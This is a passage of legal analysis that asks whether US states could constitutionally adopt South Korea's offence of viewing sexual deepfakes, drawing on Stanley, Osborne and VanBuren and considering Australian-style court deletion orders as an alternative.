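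A viewing offence would also have to survive a challenge under *Stanley*, which none of the four rulings needed to consider. If the right to watch films at home covers even obscenity, it presumably covers a deepfake. The state would need a reason like those in *Osborne*. It could argue that makers hide behind anonymous accounts on foreign platforms, much as Ohio argued that producers had gone underground, and cite the Korean police's unanswered requests. It could also argue that a ban on possession encourages people to delete the images.

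The obstacle is that *Osborne* was about protecting children from abuse. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to treat films of animal cruelty as a new category of unprotected speech simply because their harm outweighed their value, and in *VanBuren* the Vermont judges declined to add a category for intimate images. A court could follow both decisions and hold that laws against making and sharing are a less restrictive way of protecting the same women. A copy of the Korean offence would therefore probably be unconstitutional, at least as applied to people who only view the images at home.

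A US state could copy parts of South Korea's offence. It could probably punish people who buy obscene deepfakes, because *Stanley* does not protect buyers. This would not cover many fake nudes, which are not explicit enough to be obscene.

In Australia, if someone threatens to share an intimate image, the online safety regulator can order him to delete it from his own devices, and a court can fine him up to A$165,000 if he refuses. An American state could let a woman ask a court for a similar order against anyone who knowingly keeps a sexual deepfake of her, and punish only those who disobey. A person who had seen the image by accident could avoid punishment by deleting it. The state would still have to justify ordering someone to destroy something he keeps at home, but because the order would protect a particular woman who had asked for help, it would be much closer to *Osborne* than a general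 ban on viewing would be.
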